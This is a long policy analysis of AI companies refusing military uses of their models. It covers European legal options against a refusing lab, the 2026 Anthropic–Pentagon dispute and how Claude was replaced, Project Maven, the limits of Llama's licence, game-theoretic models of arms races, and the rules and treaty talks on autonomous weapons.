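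If the ministry wanted to punish the lab, it would have no close equivalent to the American supply chain risk designation. The nearest tool is in the EU's 2009 defence procurement directive, which lets a buyer exclude a bidder that it finds not reliable enough to rule out risks to national security. The evidence can include secret intelligence. A ministry could try to treat a refusal as proof of unreliability, but the exclusion covers only the contract on offer, so it wouldn't stop an aircraft maker from using the lab's model for its payroll. The lab could challenge the exclusion in a national court, though a government can avoid most of the directive by claiming that its essential security interests are at stake.

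Informal pressure would be harder to challenge. The state might own shares in the lab through Bpifrance, subsidise its computing and buy its products for schools and hospitals. Officials could withdraw any of this support without giving a reason. That would have little effect on a lab that sells mostly to foreign companies, but a lab that depends on French public contracts would probably give way without being threatened with requisition.

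If the war in Ukraine spread and France sent troops to defend an ally, the government could requisition the lab's service by decree, and the lab would have to comply. The lab could ask the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, for an urgent ruling, which can come within days. Judges would ask whether the threat was real and whether the state needed this particular company. During a war, they would be reluctant to second-guess the government about the threat. The lab would have a better chance of arguing that the state didn't need it if Mistral or an open-weight model could do the work. It would lose that argument if its model really were ahead of all the others.

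If the same lab were in Munich, the German government would have to interpret an old statute broadly enough to cover an AI model, or get parliament's approval first. Either would take time and attract attention.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that a European lab would have no designation to challenge and no regulator to appeal to. That is true, but not being designated mostly benefits the lab, and administrative courts can review both requisitions and exclusions. The greater weakness is that only the contract would protect the lab's limits on use. If the lab signed a contract without them, or was subject to a requisition, it would have no basis for enforcing them.

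### Dependence on American suppliers

European ministries rely heavily on American technology. The German armed forces' IT company chose Google in 2025 to build a closed cloud for the military, and NATO bought Palantir's Maven system the same year. A closed installation protects the data, but the customer still depends on the supplier for updates.

The events of 2026 made the risk much harder to ignore. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) said that the treatment of Anthropic had dealt a "hammer blow" to trust in American technology, just as other governments were worrying about how much they relied on it. Constantin notes that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost them overnight. Neither event concerned a European army, but together they show that an American government can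 cut off a model's users and is willing to punish a supplier that won't accept its terms. Trump's June memorandum forbids companies to disable systems that US forces depend on, but offers allied forces no such assurance.

Ball (2026), in *Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute Reverberates in European Capitals*, collected European reactions to the dispute. Marc De Vos, of the Brussels think tank Itinera, concluded that governments must control their own technology or depend on both Washington and its companies. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist in London, thought governments might buy American models anyway for fear of falling behind, push harder for shared rules, or do both. The European Policy Centre's *The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for opposing killer robots. Europe must respond* leaned towards rules and warned of a dangerous precedent for European security.

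France's agreement with Mistral came before the dispute, in December 2025, but the dispute strengthened the case for similar deals elsewhere. That makes a lab like Mistral more valuable to its government and gives it some bargaining power over price and perhaps over terms. It also makes refusing politically harder, because critics could say the lab was driving its own country's army back to American suppliers, whose contracts may allow more.

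A ministry that fears being cut off by Washington will want the model on its own machines and under its own control, as France does with Mistral. The developer then can't see how the army uses the model or stop that use. Microsoft could cut off an Israeli unit in 2025 because the unit's files were on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. European defence ministries are now spending money to escape that kind of dependence.

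## What a single company's refusal changes

A defence ministry that runs its own copy of a model does not have to worry about the developer switching it off, but it still needs a developer to sell it the next version. If one developer refuses, the ministry will ask another. Employees who object to military work often hear that somebody else would do it anyway. This is only sometimes true, and simple arithmetic helps to show when.

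### When somebody else would do it anyway

In an illustration with invented numbers, four companies sell equally good models, the military needs only one model, and each company refuses independently with probability one half. The military goes without a model only if all four refuse, which has a probability of 0.5 to the fourth power, or about 6%.

A company still deciding has slightly better odds of affecting the outcome. Its refusal keeps the model from the military only if the other three companies also refuse, which has a one-in-eight chance. Otherwise, the military buys from another company.

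The result depends heavily on the assumption that the companies decide independently.

| Illustration | Chance that the military goes without |
| --- | --- |
| Four equal suppliers decide independently | 6% |
| Eight equal suppliers decide independently | 0.4% |
| Four suppliers follow one shared rule, which forbids the work half the time | 50% |
| Three suppliers follow the shared rule and the fourth decides alone | 25% |
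| The government punishes the first of four to refuse, and each of the others then refuses only a quarter of the time | 0.8% |

A shared rule makes it eight times as likely that all four companies refuse, although no company has become more reluctant. It also makes it more likely that all four sell, since the rule may permit the work. A single company outside the rule halves its effect. A government that punishes one supplier for refusing also makes the others less likely to refuse.

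The companies had no shared rule in February 2026. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI were each negotiating with the Pentagon and debating internally what to accept. More than 875 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter backing Anthropic, quoted in Malwarebytes' *Pentagon ditches Anthropic AI over security risk and OpenAI takes over* (2026). They accused the Pentagon of playing the companies off against each other and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." They seem right about the strategy, but the remedy is awkward because competitors who agree not to sell to a customer risk an antitrust case.

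The effect of a refusal also depends on whether one supplier is clearly better. Suppose the best model is worth 100 to the military and the other three are worth 80 each. If the best supplier refuses and any of the others sells, the military loses 20. If one of the others refuses while the best supplier still sells, the military loses nothing. The loss of 20 lasts only until a rival catches up. If rivals need six months to match today's best model, the refusal delays the military's access to that level of capability by six months, and the military also goes without whatever the leader adds in the meantime.

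If an open-weight model is good enough for the job, every figure in the table falls to zero, because the developer can no longer withhold the model.

### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to identify objects such as vehicles in drone footage using software. Google supplied some of the image recognition through a reseller. After more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter and about a dozen resigned, Google told staff on 1 June 2018 that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019.

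Several companies took over the work. In March 2019 *The Intercept* reported that Anduril, a defence start-up then less than two years old, had won a Maven contract. The same month it reported that an unnamed technology company would take over Google's part and would still run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. *Business Insider* identified Palantir as the successor that December. *Forbes* reported in 2021 that Microsoft and Amazon had picked up Maven subcontracts worth about $50 million in total.

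The handover took between zero and nine months after Google's contract ended, depending on which company counts as the replacement. No public account describes Maven stopping. Google's refusal was also mild, since it gave nine months' notice. Several firms could do this kind of image recognition by 2018, so Maven looks a lot like the case of equal suppliers.

The refusal led Google to publish principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit those principles. But the companies that gained most from Google's departure were the ones least likely to have such doubts. Palantir's Maven-related contracts now have a potential value of more than $1 billion, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Even if a refusal slows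 a programme, it is also likely to shift the work to more willing suppliers.

### How long it took to replace Claude

Claude looked much harder to replace. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Claude was one of two large generative models on the Pentagon's classified networks and the only frontier model there. The reason was ease of installation and had little to do with quality. A defence official explained that Claude was the easiest to install on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's shared cloud for military operations. Google, OpenAI and xAI had built their models around their own machines or those of companies other than Amazon.

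An official hostile to Anthropic conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that a quick replacement would be difficult, because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government work. Defense One's sources expected the gap to last three months, or perhaps a year or more. Operators would have to rearrange the data they fed to the model, work out again how to share it with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and check that the new model behaved as expected.

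On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered units to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September. Many of the people who had to do it were unhappy. A Pentagon technologist told Air Force Times that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change, and a chief information officer at one federal agency planned to do the same, betting on a settlement before the deadline. People went back to using Excel for some of the work Claude had done, such as searching large datasets. Maven had prompts and automated workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. The chief executive of one contractor thought certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

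The replacement went faster than that. On 10 September Emil Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move off Anthropic on classified systems was done, that Maven had switched "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. So the Pentagon narrowly missed its own deadline. On 11 October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in a television interview that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact. He said the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Sankar also credited Palantir's commercial growth to customers' ability to choose and switch models (Stan 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

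Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy. Michael wrote the memo that justified the designation, and Sankar sells the platform on which customers switch models. Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. In March a contractor had told Air Force Times that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both accounts can be accurate, since the models changed a lot in six months, but no public test compares them on military work. The claim that the move is nearly or fully complete is more credible than the claim that the military lost nothing by it.

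The military also still had a model to use while it looked for another. Anthropic couldn't switch off the installed copies, and Hegseth had required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Air Force Times reported in March that the military was still using Claude in the conflict with Iran, weeks after the ban. The military lost staff time, workflows that people had spent months building, and probably access to newer Claude models on those networks.

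Most of that loss came from the ban, not the refusal. Anthropic had refused two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and was willing to keep supplying everything else. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the idea that it wanted either one a false narrative. If he was right, the refusal alone didn't stop the military from doing anything it planned to do. Hegseth could have kept Claude for intelligence summaries and bought another model for the uses Anthropic refused.

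A supplier with a real lead caused a disruption of about seven months, and the old model kept running for most of that time. If Michael's figure is right, the forecasts of a year or more were too pessimistic. One reason the disruption was shorter is that Google, OpenAI and xAI already had Pentagon agreements from 2025 and wanted more work. A military with no second supplier under contract would have faced a longer disruption.

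### The agencies that wanted Mythos anyway

Five weeks after the ban, Anthropic had a new model that government agencies badly wanted. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would release Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 40 got access, mostly to search their own systems for weaknesses.

Within days, federal agencies were asking the White House budget office whether they could use it. One administration official, quoted in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), claimed that every agency except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic. The official cited the Department of Energy, which worries about Chinese attacks on the power grid and does not object to a ban on autonomous weapons. Anthropic could sell to civilian agencies at the time because Judge Lin had blocked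 the wider bans in March.

On 17 April Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Two days later Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was already using Mythos. One source said other parts of the Pentagon were using it too. The 180-day phase-out still had months to run, so this may not have broken the removal order, but adopting a new Anthropic model is hard to describe as phasing the company out.

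By June, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). This would not contradict Anthropic's two limits, because its policy for Pentagon work had long allowed such operations. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* treats the waiver in Trump's June memorandum as one for Mythos, and finds it ironic that the government kept using the technology while building the legal means to push its maker aside.

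Mythos got Anthropic meetings, customers and a friendlier White House, but the record does not show that Anthropic could force the Pentagon to give in. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reported that by September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was suggesting that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", but also that Michael said the designation still applied. The Pentagon didn't concede the contract term, and three weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation.

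Demand for Mythos gave Anthropic little leverage on the point in dispute. The agencies that needed Mythos for defence had no reason to fight over weapons clauses, so their demand didn't put pressure on Hegseth. Anthropic also gave national security customers free help with securing critical software, and doesn't appear to have made access depend on the Pentagon backing down. It could hardly have done so, because withholding a defensive tool until it got its way would have supported the Pentagon's argument about suppliers with a veto.

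The government could also restrict access. In June, agency technology leaders complained that the White House had given them no clear direction on how to get or use Mythos (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*). Two weeks later, parts of the NSA lost access to its successor, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Anthropic's leverage depended on officials who could cut off the government's own access.

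Mythos helped Anthropic in court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would seek such work with a company it considered an intolerable security risk. Judge Lin used this point against the claim that Anthropic was a likely saboteur. The D.C. Circuit majority's reasoning did not depend on anyone being a saboteur, so the same facts carried little weight there.

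### Llama and the limits of a licence

A developer that publishes its model's weights can still forbid military use in the licence, as Meta did with Llama, its family of open-weight models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military tool on Llama anyway. Six researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had described the tool, ChatBIT, in a paper that June. They took an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters and trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue. ChatBIT was intended to answer questions for intelligence work and operational decisions.

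Meta responded that any PLA use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it had no practical way to enforce that policy.

First, the army can get a model without accepting anyone's terms, because copies of popular models circulate on many sites. The original Llama leaked about a week after Meta gave it to approved researchers in February 2023. Second, the developer has to learn that the army is using its model. Meta found out only because the researchers using Llama published their work, and a unit running the model on a closed network would publish nothing. Finally, the developer needs a remedy. It can declare the licence terminated and sue, but winning would not delete the copies. The defendant would also be an arm of the Chinese state, most likely in a Chinese court, and it isn't settled even in American law whether copyright protects trained parameters.

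DeepSeek's old ban on military use would have met the same obstacles, and PLA tenders now ask for its models by name.

The Llama case reveals little about how much the PLA gained. Reuters couldn't confirm what ChatBIT could do, and a Meta executive pointed out that 100,000 dialogues is a tiny amount of training data. The model was already outdated when Reuters published the story. But the case is strong evidence that a licence can fail to prevent military use.

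Licences do bind some militaries. Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama, and named Lockheed Martin and Booz Allen Hamilton among its partners. American contractors had a reason to want permission, because Meta could sue them in court and they have assets to lose. A military-use ban in an open licence therefore works best against the armed forces of the developer's own country and its allies, which may be the opposite of what the developer intended. A developer that cares who uses its model has to decide who should have access before publishing it.

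### What refusal can achieve besides denial

No single company in these cases kept a capability from a military for long. Microsoft's cut-off in Israel may also have failed to do so, since the unit had reportedly moved its recordings before Microsoft acted. A refusal can still be worth making for other reasons, though the evidence for them is uneven.

Delay is the most modest effect of a company's refusal, and its value depends on what the company objects to. A delay of some months partly meets Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons if models become more reliable in the meantime, but it helps with surveillance only if Congress uses the time to act.

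The gain in public attention was much larger. Before the dispute, hardly anybody outside the industry had heard of an "any lawful use" clause. By early March, OpenAI was publishing contract language and rewriting it within days, under pressure from a boycott and its own staff. The attention also helped commercially, at least for a while, as Claude went to the top of Apple's App Store. A company that sells only to governments and defence contractors couldn't count on such a benefit.

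OpenAI got better terms, in a limited way. The Pentagon accepted its added wording on surveillance only days after dropping a supplier that had insisted on the same kind of limit. A plausible explanation is that the Pentagon needed a replacement quickly, so OpenAI could ask for more. By the time Google signed in April, that urgency had eased, and Google settled for "should not be used for", though it may simply have asked for less. The improvement didn't spread, even though OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to everyone.

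Defenders of military work are right that a replacement with weaker limits is a real drawback of refusing. But Anthropic's alternative was to accept "all lawful uses", which would also have removed its two limits, so the fair comparison is between losing them publicly and losing them privately.

Lin's judgment helps the next company that refuses, but not as much as the D.C. Circuit's helps the next defence secretary. Anthropic's lawsuits may therefore have left other suppliers with less protection than they seemed to have in February, when nobody had tested either statute against an American company.

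Staff pressure has a mixed record. It led Google to leave a small military contract in 2018, when leaving had few consequences. In 2026, when refusing could bring a designation, about a thousand signatures didn't stop Google's classified deal. Employees can put pressure on a company that accepts military work, but after February 2026 the government was putting much more pressure on companies that refused.

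Anthropic's refusal has also made the next one easier for the Pentagon to handle. The Pentagon now wants several suppliers. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported that within weeks generals and investors were calling small firms such as EdgeRunner AI and Smack Technologies, which had 19 employees. A contractor that helps firms get onto secure Pentagon networks described a "massive increase" in demand. In February 2026 a single company's refusal could disrupt classified work across the US military. The Pentagon's secure networks now have several frontier models and software that lets users switch between them, so the next refusal will disrupt much less unless that company's model is far ahead of the others.

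## How rivalry between states has changed the limits on military AI

Anthropic was defending two limits when it refused the Pentagon in February 2026. A few years earlier, the industry's public limits went much further. Google had ruled out building AI for weapons, OpenAI banned any military use of its models, and Meta's Llama licence contained a similar ban. Most of these limits have since disappeared or now apply to fewer customers. The usual explanation is great-power competition, the rivalry among the strongest states for military and economic advantage, here chiefly between the United States and China. On this view, anyone who holds back gives an advantage to rivals who do not.

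### What the companies changed

| Company | Earlier limit | First loosening | Later changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | June 2018: no AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms | 4 February 2025: dropped the list of forbidden uses | April 2026: "any lawful government purpose" in its classified deal |
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" use | 10 January 2024: dropped those words, kept a ban on weapons | October 2025: national security use needs its approval. February 2026: "all lawful purposes" for the Pentagon |
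| Meta | No military use of Llama | 4 November 2024: exception for US national security agencies and contractors | September 2025: exception extended to more allies, NATO and EU institutions |
| Anthropic | No published exceptions for governments | June 2024: selected agencies may use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis | Early 2026: two limits left in its Pentagon policy |

Google never banned military customers. When it published its original AI principles, days after deciding to leave Project Maven, chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. In its 2025 principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but names no forbidden uses. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, the executives who announced them, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership"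 and argued that democracies should lead.

OpenAI explained the end of its blanket ban on military use mostly as a clarification. The ban also ruled out work that few people object to, and the company said it was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with tools to secure open-source software. OpenAI's public policy still forbids developing or using weapons, so it now holds ordinary customers to a stricter rule than it applies to the Pentagon.

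Anthropic loosened its terms in steps. In 2024 it made exceptions but kept its bans on designing weapons, domestic surveillance, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations. By the end of the 2025 talks with the Pentagon, it was insisting on only two limits.

Limits on who may use AI models became stricter while companies relaxed their limits on what the models may be used for. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. The US government went further in June 2026, when it put two Anthropic models under export controls for all foreigners, including those inside the United States, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Reuters reported that the Commerce Department feared Chinese or Russian military users would get the models. Rivalry clearly drove these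 restrictions. It is harder to establish whether rivalry also loosened the limits on uses, and the answer depends partly on how a race is supposed to work.

### The race argument in numbers

At a summit on military AI in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". An example with invented numbers shows what that means and when it no longer applies.

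Two states are each deciding whether to keep a limit on military AI, such as a rule that a person must approve every strike. The table shows the payoffs for one state, and the other state faces the same choice with the same payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival presses ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Press ahead, if the advantage is large | 4 | 1 |
| Press ahead, if the advantage is small | 2 | 1 |

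When the advantage is large, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing ahead whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, pressing ahead gets a state 4 instead of 3. If the rival presses ahead, doing the same gets it 1 instead of 0. Both states therefore press ahead and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back.

When the advantage is small, each state's best choice depends on the probability, *p*, that it thinks its rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 3*p* on average, and pressing ahead is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is at least as good whenever *p* is 50% or more. Two states with the same interests in both cases will both press ahead if each thinks the other is 40% likely to hold back (1.4 against 1.2), and will both hold back if each thinks the other is 60% likely to do so (1.8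 against 1.6).

The more a state gains by pressing ahead alone, the more confident each state must be in its rival's restraint to hold back itself. If pressing ahead alone earns 2.5, each state needs to be about 67% confident, and at 2.8 about 83%. At 3 or more, a state with any doubt about its rival does better by pressing ahead.

Repetition makes restraint easier to sustain even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state holds back until it catches the other cheating, then never holds back again. Cheating gains one point now and loses two points in every later round, so it doesn't benefit a state that gives the next round more than a third of the weight it gives this one. If the cheating goes unnoticed for one extra round, that threshold rises to about 58%. Late detection matters a great deal for AI because cheating can be hard to see. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that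 needs a person's approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their software.

### Which limits a race threatens

Companies and governments have argued about quite different limits on military AI, but people who make the race argument treat "holding back on military AI" as one choice.

Autonomy in small drones looks most like the prisoner's dilemma. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can finish the attack on its own still reaches the target. An army that gives up this ability while its enemy keeps it will lose many drones before they reach their targets. Cheating on an agreement to give it up is also hard to detect from outside.

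Models that are not yet reliable offer a smaller advantage, because an army whose software picks the wrong targets also hurts itself. Researchers at Fudan University also warn that fast, faulty analysis could make a local incident look like a strategic signal. That could start a war neither side wanted. The small-advantage case therefore fits these models better, at least until they improve. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons also rested on reliability, since he expected better models to remove it.

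Rival states can more easily accept a limit on military AI when breaking it would bring little advantage, and nuclear weapons are the clearest example. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Neither could check whether the other was complying, but neither could expect to gain much by letting software launch a missile.

Mass surveillance of a state's own citizens has little to do with rivalry between states. China gains nothing obvious if US agencies don't build profiles of Americans from purchased data. Some of these profiles do help to find foreign spies, but that is an argument for targeted searches. Rivalry with China is therefore a weak reason for rejecting Anthropic's limit on surveillance, and a much better one for rejecting its limit on weapons. The Pentagon's deal with OpenAI roughly fits this distinction, since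 OpenAI got extra wording on surveillance while its weapons clause added nothing to existing rules.

### Did rivalry cause the changes?

If rivalry caused companies to loosen their policies, they should have done so after the rivalry intensified, and the companies most worried about China should have loosened theirs most. Neither prediction fits the evidence very well.

Rivalry between states was already official policy when Google adopted its weapons ban in June 2018. In July 2017, China had published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in January 2018 the Pentagon had put competition with China and Russia at the top of its defence strategy. Google still agreed to its employees' demands. No comparable development between China and the United States came just before OpenAI changed its limits on military use in January 2024, and OpenAI didn't mention China when explaining the change.

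Improvements in AI models explain the 2024 changes more convincingly than rivalry does. In 2018 "military AI" mostly meant a system built for a military job. A chatbot can translate a manual or plan a strike, so a ban on military customers forbids far more than its drafters probably intended. The military also had little reason to ask for language models before they became useful. This explains why OpenAI and Anthropic narrowed their bans, but not why Google deleted a list that had named only weapons and other harmful uses.

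Meta's decision to open Llama to US agencies is probably weaker evidence for the effect of rivalry than its timing suggests. It came three days after the Reuters report on ChatBIT, but Meta could hardly have arranged its partnerships with defence contractors in that time. Washington was also debating whether to restrict open-weight models, which gave Meta a commercial reason to present Llama as an American asset. The Reuters story may have affected the timing or wording of the announcement.

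Direct military revenue can't have mattered much to Google either, since its parent company earned about $350 billion in 2024. Government cloud business mattered more, but there Google competes with Microsoft and Amazon, which had no comparable list of forbidden uses, so the rivalry was between companies rather than between states. Google also changed its principles 15 days after Trump took office, when publicly refusing to work on weapons had become politically riskier. And its staff had less power than in 2018, as they had learned when Google dismissed employees over Project Nimbus.

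Anthropic only partly fits the race argument. Amodei has been one of the industry's most outspoken executives on China, and he opened his refusal to the Pentagon by affirming the need to defend democracies against autocratic adversaries. That belief made him willing to supply the military and loosen most of Anthropic's limits, but he kept two.

Domestic politics has also shaped US limits on military AI. In October 2024 Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, and the accompanying framework prohibited national security agencies from using AI for certain purposes. In June 2026 Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance", according to the text published by the White House. China was the main competitor for both presidents, so rivalry can explain why both wanted faster adoption of AI, but not why Biden included prohibitions and Trump removed them.

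Better models probably explain most of the change in 2024, competition for government business and a new administration explain much of it in 2025, and the threat of penalties becomes the main cause in 2026. Rivalry between states made each of these changes easier to defend in public. It also gave Hegseth his best argument for the "any lawful use" clause, and it has probably changed company limits more through that clause than by persuading executives directly.

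### How each side describes the other

When the advantage is small, a state's beliefs about its rival decide the outcome, so official claims about that rival affect the race.

American officials have long cited expected Chinese and Russian behaviour as a reason not to bind themselves. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, advised against a global ban on autonomous weapons partly because it expected Russia and China not to keep their promises. Trump goes a little further in Memorandum 11, writing, without naming a country or giving an example, that "our competitors" have been deploying military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties" while earlier US administrations slowed themselves down with bureaucracy.

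In March 2026, after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin warned that unrestricted military use of AI could bring about the world of *The Terminator*. In a calmer commentary on Memorandum 11, published in June, Fudan researchers predict that when one country speeds up military use, others are likely to adjust, "generating competitive pressure to catch up". They also conclude that American suppliers have less and less room to keep independent red lines, which fits what happened that spring.

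The Fudan researchers write that "other major countries" will watch the United States and respond, but they don't discuss the PLA's own use of AI, even though PLA units had been asking for DeepSeek by name since early 2025. Trump's memorandum similarly presents American acceleration purely as a response, so each document makes its own side's next step look like a reaction. The Fudan researchers are academics and don't set Chinese policy, so their commentary is weaker evidence of Beijing's intentions than Trump's memorandum is of Washington's.

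The two documents also differ on how to address mistrust. Fudan's researchers want channels for crisis communication and incident reporting, which military AI mostly lacks. Trump orders his intelligence agencies to study foreign AI, including how other governments use and regulate it, and tells the State Department to plan how to share the findings with allies. Learning what a rival actually does could raise or lower trust. But the memorandum provides for no exchange with competitors, so the findings can't reassure them.

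### The Pentagon's own rule on autonomous weapons

Now that most suppliers accept "any lawful use", government rules set many of the limits that company policies used to set. The main American rule on weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new weapons of this kind before development starts and again before the military fields them.

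Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Outsiders also can't tell how strict the reviews are, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about them (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

The wording matters particularly for OpenAI because its weapons clause depends on an existing rule that requires "human control", while the 2023 directive refers to human *judgment*. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that no current rule requires human control in the contract's sense, in which case the clause would forbid almost nothing.

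In Memorandum 11 Trump told Hegseth to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to American policy.

Specialists have argued over what the update should cover. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommends tighter definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "agentic warfare" interchangeably. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a bigger change, which is to treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would matter a lot to language model developers. A model that drafts a target list can fall outside weapons review altogether under a definition centred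 on the drone or missile, but the system it belongs to could need a review under CSIS's definition.

Congress may write part of the rule into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a requirement for human judgment that doesn't define such judgment, along with duties to report incidents and share test results with Congress. The reporting duties may matter more, since Congress now has little to check the Pentagon's assurances against.

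Limits on military AI also depend on having staff to apply them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in October that the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts as of February, according to Defense News' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan, 29 were unfinished in April. The plan's working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including writing guidance on generative AI.

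Deployment is moving much faster. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

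### What China says it would accept

In 2018 China told a UN expert group that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In 2021 it urged states, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI.

China's first offer is much narrower than it sounds. In a 2022 paper, China proposed to prohibit only weapons that combine several features, including having no human intervention at any stage, being impossible to stop once launched, and being able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon that it can't switch off, so China could accept its own ban and still build nearly everything that the American directive covers.

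China has no publicly known equivalent to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, so outsiders have even less basis for holding the PLA to account. PLA researchers worry about human oversight, as the debate over DeepSeek showed, but outsiders cannot tell whether their warnings lead to orders.

### The summits on responsible military AI

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of meetings called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The agreements from these meetings are voluntary, which should make them easy to sign.

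In The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. A similar number endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

At Seoul, China stopped signing the voluntary texts on military AI, but the United States kept supporting them until Trump took office. Similarly, the United States voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 and against the next one a year later. The timing of the American reversal again points to domestic politics, although an American official could cite Seoul as proof that China won't commit even to a voluntary text.

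### The Geneva talks of November 2026

Talks on a binding autonomous weapons treaty take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement with 128 member states that limits weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They had discussed the issue for more than ten years before their review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026.

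Supporters of a treaty proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

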